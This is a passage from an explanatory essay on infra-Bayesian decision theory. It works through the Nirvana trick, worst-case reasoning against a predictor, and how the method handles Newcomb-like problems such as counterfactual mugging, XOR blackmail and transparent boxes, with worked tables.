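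An agent that forgot about tails would refuse to pay, as causal and evidential decision theorists do. It would value paying at −0.1 or 1.9 and refusing at 2 or 0, so refusing has the better worst case. To pay after seeing heads, an agent needs more than the bonus. It also has to remember what each guess would have given it on tails. Someone who thinks the lost prize should no longer matter will reject this update rule for the same reason they reject policy selection.

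### The rule for an unlimited bonus

We can apply the same reasoning to any problem with finitely many policies. Write U(π, g) for the agent's expected payoff, leaving out the bonus, when it follows policy π and the predictor acts on a guess g about the whole policy. Write q(π, g) for the probability that the agent does something that contradicts g. With a bonus of B, the policy is worth

V_B(π) = min over g of [U(π, g) + B × q(π, g)]

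Murphy can always guess π itself. The agent can't contradict that guess, so the policy is never worth more than U(π, π), however large the bonus. For any guess that the agent has some chance of contradicting, the expression in brackets grows without limit as B grows, and Murphy eventually stops using that guess. With an unlimited bonus, the value becomes

V(π) = min of U(π, g) over all g with q(π, g) = 0

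In words, a policy is worth its worst result over the guesses it has no chance of falsifying.

If we assume the predictor is always right, π has the value U(π, π). The two methods therefore give a policy the same value unless some wrong guess is both harmful and untested, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a traveller left in the desert can't show that he would have paid.

The formula also shows how large a limited bonus needs to be. Murphy has nothing to gain from a wrong guess g if

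B ≥ (U(π, π) − U(π, g)) / q(π, g)

For paying in counterfactual mugging, this is (0.45 + 0.05) / 0.5 = 1. The required bonus rises quickly as chances to prove the guess wrong become rarer. If the coin lands heads only once in a hundred tosses, the bonus has to be at least 99. With Kosoy's bonus of 2, Murphy would guess "refuse", and the agent would value paying at only 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019. It would still prefer paying to refusing, which is worth 0, but it would accept a sure 0.02 to skip the game, even though paying earns an average of 0.989 per round when the predictor foresees it.

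### From guesses to sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, so Kosoy and Appel had to express the game against Murphy in that form. Closed convex sets of distributions were already known as credal sets. Aryal and colleagues note that Isaac Levi, who also wrote about Newcomb's problem, helped establish them as a way to represent beliefs.

A predictor differs from an ordinary environment because it responds not only to what the agent does but also to what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. We can remove this difference by fixing the predictor's guess in advance. For example, a predictor whose guess is fixed as "one box" fills the opaque box and from then on responds only to the agent's actions. Each guess gives one ordinary environment, and Murphy chooses among these environments. An extra rule sends the agent to Nirvana if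 its action contradicts the guess.

Different sets of environments can represent the same hypothesis. Suppose the agent has two actions, and Murphy can choose between an environment that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. Adding an environment that shows 0 after one action and 1 after the other doesn't change the hypothesis, because whatever the agent does, Murphy could already produce the same result. Kosoy and Appel therefore describe a hypothesis by a belief function, which gives, for each policy, the set of distributions over histories that Murphy can bring about. A policy-to-outcome map is the special case in which each set contains a single distribution.

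If the game never ends, Kosoy and Appel also require that choices in the distant future have little effect on what happens now, and they use this to prove that a best policy exists. In repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor can decide whether to fill the box based on whether it expects the agent to take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not based on whether it expects the agent to do so forever.

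### Infinite reward, maximal reward and missing probability

Kosoy and Appel first developed the theory in detail with an infinite reward for contradicting a guess, so even a tiny chance of proving a guess wrong makes that guess useless to Murphy. But the infinite reward complicates the mathematics. Murphy must always have a way to keep the agent out of Nirvana, or the agent would pursue a reward that never comes and ignore everything else. Updating is also awkward, because excluding a history that ends in Nirvana would add an infinite amount to the offset b.

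A tidier version keeps all the values finite by giving the agent the highest possible reward at every step after it proves a guess wrong, but this bonus is worth little if the proof comes late. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent multiplies the reward at step n by γⁿ, and we scale the total so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. Reaching Nirvana at step t is then worth γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and t = 500, this is less than 0.007, so Murphy may still guess wrongly if doing so lowers the agent's reward enough in the meantime. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.9999, values the same event at about 0.95. Rare tests also remain a problem, as with the biased coin.

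The theory can also do without a reward, by making some of the probability disappear. A contribution gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, as a probability distribution does, but the numbers may add up to less than 1. The missing part stands for contradiction. A supracontribution is a set of contributions that satisfies four conditions:

- It contains the contribution that gives 0 to every outcome.
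- It is closed.
- It is convex.
- It is downward-closed, which means that reducing any of the numbers in one of its members gives another member.

We can think of a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution θ belongs to it to degree p, where p is the largest number from 0 to 1 for which pθ is in the supracontribution.

In this version the agent tries to minimise its expected loss, where 0 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss. When the agent contradicts a guess, the history stops and its probability is dropped. The dropped probability adds nothing to the loss, so a contradiction counts the same as the best outcome.

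In counterfactual mugging, the loss is 0 for getting the prize, 1 for paying, and 10/11 (about 0.909) for getting nothing. The expected losses are as follows.

| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.909 = 0.455 |
| Agent refuses | ½ × 0 = 0 | 0.909 |

In the two entries with a single term, the guess is wrong and half the probability is missing. Paying has a worst case of 0.5, which corresponds to a payoff of 0.45, and refusing has a worst case of 0.909, which corresponds to a payoff of 0, so the agent pays.

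In a single round, the loss of probability may be too small to deter Murphy. If the coin lands heads one time in ten, an agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.1 when Murphy guesses correctly and 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818 when Murphy guesses wrongly. Repeating the game solves this because each wrong guess removes a tenth of the remaining probability, leaving only about half a percent after 50 wrong guesses. Over many rounds, Murphy would lose nearly all the probability by guessing wrongly more than occasionally, so the average loss in the worst case approaches 0.1.

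This version makes the Nirvana trick seem less arbitrary. One of the theory's developers has said that the trick began as a strange hack that happened to work, and that it now follows directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics. Elegance is a reason to prefer missing probability to an invented reward, but it doesn't show that a contradiction should count as the best possible outcome.

None of these versions helps against a harmful guess that the agent has no chance of contradicting. For such cases, Kosoy and Appel also developed a variant of the infinite reward that gives the agent an infinitesimal chance of reaching Nirvana whenever a guess differs from its policy. Murphy then avoids every wrong guess, so each policy has the same value as under the always-right assumption. The drawback is that the agent has to consider events with probability zero.

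### Predictors that make mistakes

If the predictor is sometimes wrong, the agent may receive the payoffs for wrong forecasts. A reader pointed out to Kosoy that the model would have to use the true payoffs for those cases. She answered that the agent can treat an imperfect predictor as a perfect one with random noise added. Murphy guesses what the agent will do, and the noise sometimes makes the predictor act against that guess. The agent receives the bonus for contradicting Murphy's guess, but not when only the noise makes the predictor wrong.

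In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, the predictor does what Murphy's guess calls for with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1. The expected payoffs become:

| | Murphy guesses one box | Murphy guesses both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $900,000 | $100,000 + B |
| Agent takes both boxes | $901,000 + B | $101,000 |

With a large bonus B, Murphy guesses correctly, and the agent compares $900,000 for taking one box with $101,000 for taking both, the same figures an evidential decision theorist would use. The agent again takes one box once B exceeds $1,000, and taking one box reaches its full value of $900,000 once B reaches $800,000.

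This answers the reader's point because it keeps all the payoffs for the predictor's real mistakes. But it assumes that the predictor's errors behave like noise and that the predictor correctly foresees each choice 90 percent of the time, which is the reading Levi questioned.

### Agents that can toss a coin

The restriction to deterministic policies is essential when the bonus is large. Suppose B is $10 million and the agent secretly tosses a fair coin to decide between one box and both. If Murphy guesses "one box", the agent expects

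½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $11,001,000 = $6,000,500

If Murphy guesses "both boxes", it expects

½ × $10,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $5,000,500

Even the lower figure is far higher than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box, so the agent would toss the coin in the hope of collecting a bonus that doesn't exist. With an infinite bonus, every policy that mixes the two choices would seem infinitely good.

Kosoy and Appel solve this by making the coin part of the environment. Tossing it becomes an action, which Murphy can guess like any other. The hypothesis describes how the coin behaves, so it can also cover agents that can't randomise well, such as a robot too small to carry a good random number generator. The description of the problem then has to specify what the predictor does if it forecasts a toss.

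It is harder to deal with an agent that has random bits the predictor can't see, and a predictor that forecasts only the probability of each choice. No single action can prove such a forecast wrong. Kosoy's idea is to test the forecasts over many rounds by imagining a gambler who bets against the predictor. In repeated Newcomb's problem, the gambler always bets on one box. If the forecast gives one box a probability of p, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars when the agent takes one box and loses $1 when it takes both. The bet is fair if the forecast is accurate, because

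p × (1/p − 1) − (1 − p) × 1 = 0

A hypothesis then sets a limit on the gambler's total winnings, and the agent reaches Nirvana if the gambler exceeds it.

Suppose the limit is $100 and the agent always takes one box. The gambler never loses, and wins 25 cents in every round where p is 0.8, so 400 such rounds would reach the limit. To keep the gambler's winnings below the limit forever, Murphy has to raise p towards 1 quickly.

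We can also calculate how much this costs the agent. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability p, as in the version Hoang studied. In each round, the agent expects to miss (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The gambler wins 1/p − 1, which equals (1 − p)/p and so is at least 1 − p. The agent's expected loss is therefore never more than a million times what the gambler wins. This means the agent's total expected loss is at most $100 million, however long the game lasts. Over a million rounds, that is at most $100 per round, so the agent averages nearly $1,000,000.

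The agent doesn't know which limit to use, so Kosoy gives it a family of hypotheses with different limits. She wants an accurate predictor to fail the test for only finitely many limits, and a consistently inaccurate one to fail for all of them. Bets with a fixed $1 stake don't quite achieve this. If the agent keeps deciding by coin toss and the predictor correctly forecasts 50 percent every time, the gambler's winnings will eventually exceed any limit by luck alone. This wouldn't happen if the gambler started with a fixed sum and stopped when it ran out. That gambler would never lose money if the agent always took one box, so the calculation above would still hold.

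### Whether the bonus changes the problem

When Kosoy proposed the method, a reader asked whether it formalised the wrong problem, since it gives an enormous reward to an agent that takes one box after the predictor forecast two, and that agent is supposed to get nothing.

She replied that we should judge the agent by what it does. When a problem like this is repeated, the agent will learn to get the highest reward available, and an observer will have to admit that it behaves rationally, however it represents the world. The reader was largely satisfied and suggested another way to picture the bonus. We could keep the original payoffs and add Bob, perhaps the scientist who built the predictor, who will pay a billion dollars to anyone who proves it wrong. Maximin then leads to taking one box. The reader still wondered why maximin was the right rule.

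Kosoy's reply seems right for a perfect predictor, because the cases with altered payoffs never occur and the agent's real winnings are the same as before. But the agent now believes in a bonus that nobody will pay, which is harmless only if the agent can't try to collect it. An agent with a secret coin would toss it to try to win a billion from Bob, who doesn't exist. For such an agent, the hypothesis needs the betting test or something like it.

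Another critic asked why we need the reward at all. If we add infinitely good outcomes only so that maximin will ignore them, we could just cross out the cases where the prediction is wrong. On this view, the method gives no independent reason to ignore those cases, since we chose the reward to make maximin ignore them.

Kosoy agreed that the reward is unnecessary, since missing probability has the same effect. But it matters how the contradicted case is removed. Suppose the agent pays in counterfactual mugging and Murphy guesses "refuse". Only heads contradicts the guess. If we delete the heads history and scale the rest back up to a probability of 1, the agent is certain to see tails and get nothing. Paying then has a worst case of 0, the same as refusing, so the agent has no reason to pay. A supracontribution avoids this by not scaling the remaining probability back up.

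We could instead delete every guess that differs from the agent's policy, even if nothing would test the guess. That leaves exactly one guess for each policy, so there is no worst case to pick out, and we are back to assuming the predictor is always right. The Nirvana trick requires less, because we only have to compare what the agent does with what Murphy guessed it would do. We don't have to say what the forecast would have been under another policy.

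The critic is still right that the method doesn't discover how the predictor works. Whoever writes the hypothesis has to specify what the predictor forecasts and what it does with each forecast, much as Yudkowsky and Soares need someone to supply a graph. Kosoy's main reply was that the critic had overlooked learning. She cares about agents that start with many hypotheses and have to find out which predictors exist, and she thinks worst-case hypotheses like this one suit those agents better than the classical alternatives. The critic wasn't persuaded. A single game of Newcomb's problem can't settle the disagreement, because crossing out the two cells gives the same answer with less effort.

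### Best-case reasoning with a penalty

The method can also be reversed by replacing Murphy with a friend who makes whichever guess is best for the agent, and replacing the bonus with a penalty C for contradicting the guess. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is then worth $1,000,000, because the friend guesses it correctly. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 − C or $1,000, whichever is larger. With no penalty, the agent takes both boxes. It takes one box once C exceeds $1,000, and the value of taking both falls to $1,000 once C reaches $1,000,000. These thresholds are the same as for the bonus.

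Counterfactual mugging works the same way. With a penalty of 2, paying is worth 0.45 if the friend guesses correctly and −1.05 if not, while refusing is worth 0 or −0.5. The friend guesses correctly whichever policy the agent chooses, so the agent pays. A penalty has to be combined with best-case reasoning. If an agent combined an infinite penalty with worst-case reasoning, it would expect Murphy to guess wrongly whatever it did, so every policy would look equally bad.

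The bonus makes a correct guess the worst case, so a pessimistic agent compares the two payoffs it would get if the predictor is right. An optimistic agent facing the penalty compares the same two payoffs, because a correct guess is then the best case, so pessimism isn't what makes the agent take one box.

The two versions differ when a wrong guess is never tested. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor leaves the large one empty if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take both on seeing it empty. An agent that always takes both boxes will find the large one empty and receive $1,000. Best-case reasoning values this policy at $1,001,000, because the friend can guess that the agent would take only the large box if it were empty. The agent would then find the large box full and take both, so the guess would never be proved wrong. Worst-case reasoning gives the policy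 its true value of $1,000. Kosoy also prefers the worst case because it gives a learning agent a guaranteed minimum, and she says best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee.

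## When the two methods choose the same policy

Suppose the agent has a policy-to-outcome map M, which gives the always-right assumption a definite meaning. The agent can choose the policy that does best under M. Or it can assume Murphy picks the guess, use M to work out what follows from each guess, and choose the policy with the best worst case. Perhaps nobody can supply such a map in practice, but we need a fixed one to see where the two choices differ.

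The comparison is simplest in the version of Kosoy's method with missing probability, where losses run from 0 to 1 and a history that contradicts Murphy's guess drops out. Write C(π) for the set of histories in which the agent acts as π prescribes, whatever it observes. If the predictor is always right, the expected loss of π is

loss(π) = Σ M(π)(x) × L(x)

where x ranges over histories and L(x) is the loss in each. If Murphy guesses g, events follow M(g) until the agent does something that g doesn't prescribe. Only the histories in C(π) survive, so the worst case is

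worst(π) = max over g of Σ M(g)(x) × L(x), with x ranging over C(π)

Since Murphy can guess correctly, worst(π) is never lower than loss(π). It is higher only if some wrong guess hurts the agent and enough of that guess's probability survives.

### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the letter comes if the house is sound and the agent would pay, or if the house has termites and the agent would refuse. Let the chance of termites be 1 percent. Losses are in millions of dollars, so the $1,000,000 of damage is a loss of 1 and the $1,000 payment is a loss of 0.001.

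Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If Murphy guesses "pay", the letter arrives whenever the house is sound, and the agent pays. In the other 1 percent of cases, the house has termites and no letter arrives. If Murphy guesses "refuse", no letter arrives when the house is sound, and the agent loses nothing. The letter arrives only when there are termites. The agent then pays, which contradicts the guess, so that 1 percent of cases is not counted.

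| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 |
| Agent refuses | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

Paying has a worst-case loss of 0.01099 ($10,990) and refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.01 ($10,000), so the agent refuses. Each policy's worst-case loss is also its loss when the predictor is always right.

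In Newcomb's problem, the theory makes the same choice as evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega is wrong, but in XOR blackmail their choices differ. An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter and rules out mistakes pays, because paying means a loss of 0.001 and refusing means a loss of 1. This difference helps with a common suspicion, raised by a reader of one introduction, that the Nirvana trick only disguises zero credence in Omega being wrong.

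The infra-Bayesian agent still refuses after the letter arrives, because the update rule that made it pay in counterfactual mugging also includes the cases without a letter. If Murphy guessed "pay", those cases contribute a loss of 0.01, so the total loss is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. If Murphy guessed "refuse", those cases contribute nothing, and the total loss is 0 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. The worst-case losses are therefore 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, the same as before the letter. An agent that forgot the cases without a letter would compare a worst-case loss of 0.00099 for paying with 0.01 for refusing, and would pay. The two theories therefore differ here over what to remember after an observation, but treat the predictor's mistakes in much the same way.

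The suspicion is harder to answer if we compare maximin with an evidential agent that conditions on whole policies before any letter arrives. That agent also expects a loss of 0.01099 from paying and 0.01 from refusing, so it refuses, and it pays in counterfactual mugging too. Unlike maximin, it needs a nonzero probability for each of its own policies, but the two methods make the same choices in both problems. To find a problem where they choose differently, we need a harmful guess that the agent never gets to contradict.

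### When only a full box tests the guess

Such a guess exists in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the large box full. Schwarz criticises functional decision theory for several recommendations, including taking one box here. If the predictor is always right, an agent that would take one box gets $1,000,000, and one that would take both gets $1,000.

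To keep the table small, suppose the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. Let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000 and 0.999 for $1,000.

| | Murphy guesses "one box if full" | Murphy guesses "both if full" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would take one box if full | Box full, agent gets $1,000,000: loss 0 | Box empty, agent gets $1,000: loss 0.999 |
| Agent would take both if full | Box full, agent contradicts the guess: loss 0 | Box empty, agent gets $1,000: loss 0.999 |

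Against either policy, Murphy guesses "both if full". The box stays empty, so the agent never shows what it would have done with a full one. Both policies have a worst case of 0.999, so they tie under maximin, although one would earn a thousand times as much from a predictor that is always right. Even an unlimited bonus wouldn't break the tie, because the agent has no chance of contradicting this guess. Repeating the game wouldn't break it either, since Murphy can make the same guess every round without losing any probability.

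An indifferent agent might happen to pick the better policy. Kosoy notes that maximin does strictly worse in some variants. Offering the agent $2,000 to skip the game creates such a variant. Skipping guarantees $2,000 and playing guarantees only $1,000, so the agent skips. If the predictor is always right, the agent gives up $998,000 by skipping.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, with being left in the desert in place of finding the box empty. Kosoy and Appel's variant with an infinitesimal chance of reaching Nirvana does give the right policy in both problems.

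### How noise restores one-boxing

Suppose we add a little noise to the transparent problem. The predictor still fills the box for every agent it expects to take one box, but it also fills it 10 percent of the time for agents it expects to take both. An agent that takes both boxes can then get $1,001,000, so we rescale the loss to 0 for that amount, about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and about 0.999 for $1,000.

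In a single round, the agent is still indifferent between the two policies. If Murphy guesses "both if full", the box is empty with probability 0.9, and both policies lose 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899. Neither policy loses anything in the other 10 percent of cases, because an agent that takes both boxes gets the best possible outcome and one that takes one box contradicts the guess.

Over several rounds, the difference between a good outcome and a contradiction begins to matter. When the agent takes both boxes, no probability disappears, so Murphy can make the same guess every time and the average loss stays at 0.899. When the agent takes one box, every wrong guess removes a tenth of the remaining probability. If Murphy guesses wrongly in m rounds out of n, the average loss is

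0.9^m × (0.999 × m + 0.001 × (n − m)) / n

Murphy picks the m that makes this largest.

| Rounds | Wrong guesses that suit Murphy best | Worst case if the agent takes one box on seeing it full | Worst case if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.899 |

After nine wrong guesses, another would lower the probability too much for the agent's added loss to benefit Murphy. In a long game, nine bad rounds hardly affect the average loss, so the worst case approaches 0.001, the loss when the predictor forecasts the agent correctly.

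Two rounds are enough for the agent to prefer one box, but it needs more to value the game properly. If it is offered $200,000 a round to skip (a loss of 0.800), it would rather skip a two-round game than play it, but it would rather play a ten-round game. With a correct forecast, playing is worth $1,000,000 a round in either game.

Rarer noise makes this slower. If the predictor fills the box by mistake only once in a thousand times, the agent needs about 10,000 rounds to bring the worst case down to 0.037. The direction of the noise also matters. If the predictor's only error is sometimes leaving the box empty for agents who would take one box, the box is never full after the guess "both if full", so Murphy could safely keep making that guess.

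Evidential decision theory also has trouble with transparent boxes. Without noise, nobody sees a full box and takes both, so the value of taking both given a full box is undefined. Adding noise makes the value defined, but an agent that has seen the million then compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both.

### When an empty box tests the guess

In the other transparent problem, which separated worst-case from best-case reasoning, the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the large box empty. The best policy under the map is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the large box full and collects $1,001,000.

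Maximin chooses the same policy in one round without noise. To leave the large box empty, Murphy would have to guess that the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty. But the agent would then see the empty box and take it alone, which contradicts the guess with certainty, so Murphy can't use that guess. Murphy can't use any other wrong guess either, so the worst case for this policy is the full $1,001,000. Policies that take both boxes when the large one is empty are still worth only $1,000.

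If the predictor is right, an agent willing to take only an empty box and leave $1,000 behind never has to do so, because that willingness keeps the box full, even though it may look foolish. The two transparent problems differ only in which situation the predictor makes a guess about, yet maximin solves one immediately and can't solve the other without noise. This is because only in the first problem does a harmful guess bring about the situation that would test it.

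### Coordinating with oneself

Maximin can also choose a different policy from the other method in a single round but the same policy when the problem repeats. In Kosoy's self-coordination problem, Omega tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses one of three buttons. C always pays $3. A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise.

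If the predictor is always right, the agent should press A after both results, or B after both, and get $4. Let the loss be 0 for $4, 0.25 for $3 and 1 for nothing. If the agent always presses A, Murphy can guess "A on heads, B on tails". On heads, the agent presses A as predicted but gets nothing, because Murphy expected B on tails. On tails, the agent contradicts the guess, which adds no loss, so the expected loss is ½ × 1 = 0.5. Always pressing C has a worst-case loss of 0.25, so an agent planning for the worst case presses C in a single round.

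Each wrong guess against A halves the probability Murphy has left. Over n rounds, m such guesses produce an average loss of (½)^m × m / n, which is at most 0.5/n. Always pressing A ties with always pressing C over two rounds and beats it over three or more.

An agent using causal or evidential decision theory can keep pressing C however long the game lasts. Suppose it starts out thinking all nine of its policies are equally likely. When it sees heads, it thinks there is only a one-third chance that it would press A on tails, so pressing A is worth about $1.33 and it prefers the sure $3 from C. If it comes to expect that it will press C, it will be right, and it will have even less reason to try A. Ruling out mistakes by Omega doesn't help, because the problem is the agent's prediction of itself. An agent that selects a whole policy avoids this problem, much as Dai's revised theory let two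 copies coordinate.

Kosoy uses a prisoner's dilemma to make the same point. After the coin toss, the agent plays against the move Omega predicts it would have made if the coin had landed the other way. The payoffs are the same as earlier: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting always adds 1 to its payoff. Always cooperating is the best policy when the predictor is right. Under maximin, always cooperating ties with cooperating on only one side of the coin if there is a single round, and is better if there are two or more.

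### Pseudocausal and stable problems

In 2025, Kosoy defined classes of problems that can be used to distinguish these cases. A problem is formally causal if, for any two policies, the map gives the same probability to every history compatible with both. The probability of a history then doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in situations that don't arise in it. In a single round of such a problem, the two methods choose the same policy. A wrong guess g leaves only histories compatible with both g and the agent's policy π, and M(g) and M(π) give those histories the same probabilities, so the loss can't be higher than loss(π). Newcomb's problem is formally causal because no history is compatible with both taking one box and taking two.

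A pseudocausal problem satisfies a weaker condition:

If every history that can happen under M(π) is in C(π′), then M(π′) = M(π).

The two methods choose the same policy when outcomes never depend on what a policy would do in situations that have probability zero under it. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition, although it isn't formally causal. What the agent would do on heads affects the prize on tails, but heads comes up half the time. XOR blackmail also meets it, because the agent has some chance of receiving a letter under either policy.

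A problem is stable if it has at least one optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories are all in C(π*) is also optimal. Every pseudocausal problem is stable, because in such a problem a policy whose possible histories all agree with π* must have the same outcomes as π*. Kosoy states the reverse implication, which must be a slip, since her own example, the transparent problem with the empty box, is stable but not pseudocausal. Readers may also see the condition she calls stability referred to as "pseudocausality".

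The decision problem in which the box is full isn't stable. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw a full box only ever sees an empty one. Its actions there match the best policy, but it gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

For stable problems with finitely many actions, observations and rounds per episode, a theorem guarantees that the methods converge when the agent meets the problem again and again. Suppose the agent discounts later episodes by a factor γ. As it becomes more patient, so that γ approaches 1,

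| min worst(π) − min loss(π) | → 0

where both minimums are over policies for the whole repeated game and both losses are discounted averages. Any family of policies that approaches the best worst case also approaches the best result under the always-right assumption.

This theorem has a published proof, and its main idea explains the noisy example:

1. Let L* be the lowest loss per episode when the predictor is always right. Murphy can always guess correctly, so the best worst case is at least L*.
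2. Let the agent follow π* in every episode. If it has no chance of contradicting some guess, stability implies that the guess is itself an optimal policy, so the loss is only L*.
3. Every guess that costs the agent more than L* therefore loses some probability. Since Murphy has only finitely many guesses that matter, there is a number r below 1 such that each harmful guess leaves at most a fraction r.
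4. After m harmful guesses in n episodes, the average loss is at most r^m, and also at most L* + m/n.
5. If m stays small, m/n vanishes in a long game. If m grows, r^m vanishes. The worst case therefore approaches L*.

In the noisy transparent problem, r is 0.9. The closer r is to 1, the more episodes the agent needs.

Kosoy also states, without a proof, that for any stable problem the two methods agree once the number of repetitions is large enough. Even then, a policy with the best worst case may not be best when the predictor is right, at least if policies can depend on earlier rounds. For example, in the noisy transparent problem over 100 rounds, an agent could always take one box from a full pair, except that it takes both in the last round if the box has been full every time. Murphy's most harmful sequence still has nine wrong guesses in the earlier rounds, so the agent's worst case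 doesn't change. Maximin therefore ranks this policy equally with taking one box throughout, but with a correct forecast the policy gives up about $899,000 in the last round. The published theorem allows this, because one bad round in a long game barely changes the average.

The theorem leaves out unstable problems. Kosoy thinks the stronger condition of pseudocausality is very natural, because a real agent is never completely certain what problem it faces. If it sees something that should have had probability zero, it ought to conclude that it is in a different problem. This is a good reason to regard the perfectly noiseless box as an idealisation. The argument is less helpful for an agent that meets a nearly perfect predictor only a few times, since such a problem counts as pseudocausal but may still take thousands of rounds to reach the right result.

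One commenter attributed the limitation to looking at an environment's statistics and ignoring how it works inside, and guessed that solving the transparent problem would take some form of logical uncertainty. A reply objected that infra-Bayesian hypotheses do reflect the structure of these problems. That is true in that the hypothesis specifies what the predictor does with each guess. But the commenter seems right about the full box. If Murphy keeps the box empty, nothing that happens in the game distinguishes the better policy from the worse one, although someone who read the predictor's program could tell them apart.

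### Disambiguative decision theory

So far, Murphy has used the whole map. Kosoy's 2025 formulation, which she calls disambiguative decision theory, shows that the agent needs less. It has a single belief Θ, a supracontribution over histories that include its own actions. To evaluate a policy, it keeps the part of each contribution that is compatible with that policy. It then chooses

the policy π that minimises max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) × L(x), with x ranging over C(π)

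The belief is ambiguous about what the agent will do, and considering a policy removes that ambiguity, which explains the name.

A policy-to-outcome map can be turned into such a belief by taking the smallest supracontribution that contains M(π) for every π. The rule then gives the same worst cases, but the belief no longer records which policy each distribution came from. In Newcomb's problem, it contains "the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000" and "the agent takes both and gets $1,000", along with their mixtures and reductions. It contains nothing about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An evidential decision theorist needs probabilities for its own policies in addition to the map.

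Kosoy uses functional decision theory as the gold standard in these comparisons, though she doubts that its counterfactuals have a strict meaning. She is aware of this tension and has suggested precommitment as another standard.

The rule has a property that she calls odd. Adding the same amount to every loss can change the agent's choice, because the extra loss applies only to histories that survive. In most decision theories, this addition would change nothing. For example, suppose we add a constant k to each loss in a single round of self-coordination. The worst case becomes ½ × (1 + k) for always pressing A, as long as k is below 1, and 0.25 + k for C. The agent switches from C to A when k exceeds 0.5.

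Changing the constant has the same effect as changing the size of the bonus. With the original losses, a contradiction counts the same as winning $4. With k = 0.5 it counts the same as winning $6, and any higher k makes the risk of contradiction too great for Murphy. The choice in a single round therefore depends partly on where we put the zero of the loss scale. Kosoy suspects that learning makes this dependence inevitable, since a learning agent needs bounds on its losses, but she says she isn't ready to give the argument.

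Letting the constant grow without limit removes the dependence and gives what Kosoy calls idealised disambiguative decision theory. For a belief that comes from a map, Murphy can then use only guesses that the agent has no chance of contradicting, as with an unlimited bonus. Kosoy states that in any stable problem, every policy this theory selects is also best under the always-right assumption, with no repetition needed. She gives no proof, but this follows quickly from the definitions. Each policy's worst-case loss is at least its loss with a correct forecast, and so at least L*. Stability means that π* achieves L* in the worst case, so any policy that ties with it must also have a loss of L* when the predictor is right. In a pseudocausal problem the converse holds too, so the theory selects every optimal policy.

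Kosoy nevertheless thinks this version is incompatible with learning, because it depends discontinuously on probabilities. In the transparent problem, an agent that takes one box from a full pair expects only $1,000 if the noise is exactly zero, but $1,000,000 if the noise is one in a billion. The agent could not learn which of these worlds it is in from any realistic amount of experience. The ordinary version's valuation changes gradually as the noise falls, but this means it needs more rounds.

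The table shows the policy each method chooses in the problems above, with evidential decision theory for comparison. "Many rounds" means the ordinary version of maximin, without the infinite or infinitesimal rewards. Where a choice depends on the agent's beliefs about itself, the last column shows what an agent chooses if it starts out thinking all its policies are equally likely.

| Problem | Type | Predictor always right | Maximin, one round | Maximin, many rounds | Evidential decision theory |
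|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Formally causal | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pseudocausal | Pay | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| XOR blackmail | Pseudocausal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Self-coordination | Pseudocausal | A both times, or B both times | C | A both times, or B both times | C |
| Prisoner's dilemma across the coin toss | Pseudocausal | Cooperate | Tied | Cooperate | Defect |
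| Transparent boxes, forecast about the empty box | Stable, not pseudocausal | One box if empty, both if full | One box if empty, both if full | One box if empty, both if full | Undefined |
| Transparent boxes, forecast about the full box | Not stable | One box if full | Indifferent | Indifferent | Undefined |
| The same with 10 percent noise | Pseudocausal | One box if full | Indifferent | One box if full | Both boxes |
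| Parfit's hitchhiker, perfect driver | Not stable | Pay | Indifferent | Indifferent | Undefined |

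## Why plan for the worst case: learning guarantees and experiments

Kosoy's main argument for maximin is about agents that learn. It goes like this:

1. The world is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe it exactly.
2. A hypothesis can still describe one property of the world correctly and leave the rest open.
3. By learning which properties hold, an agent can secure, on average and in the long run, at least the best worst case that any true property allows.
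4. In repeated Newcomb's problem, one true property is that the predictor foresees the agent's choice. The best worst case given that property is what taking one box earns.
5. So the agent comes to earn what taking one box earns.

### Learning part of the truth

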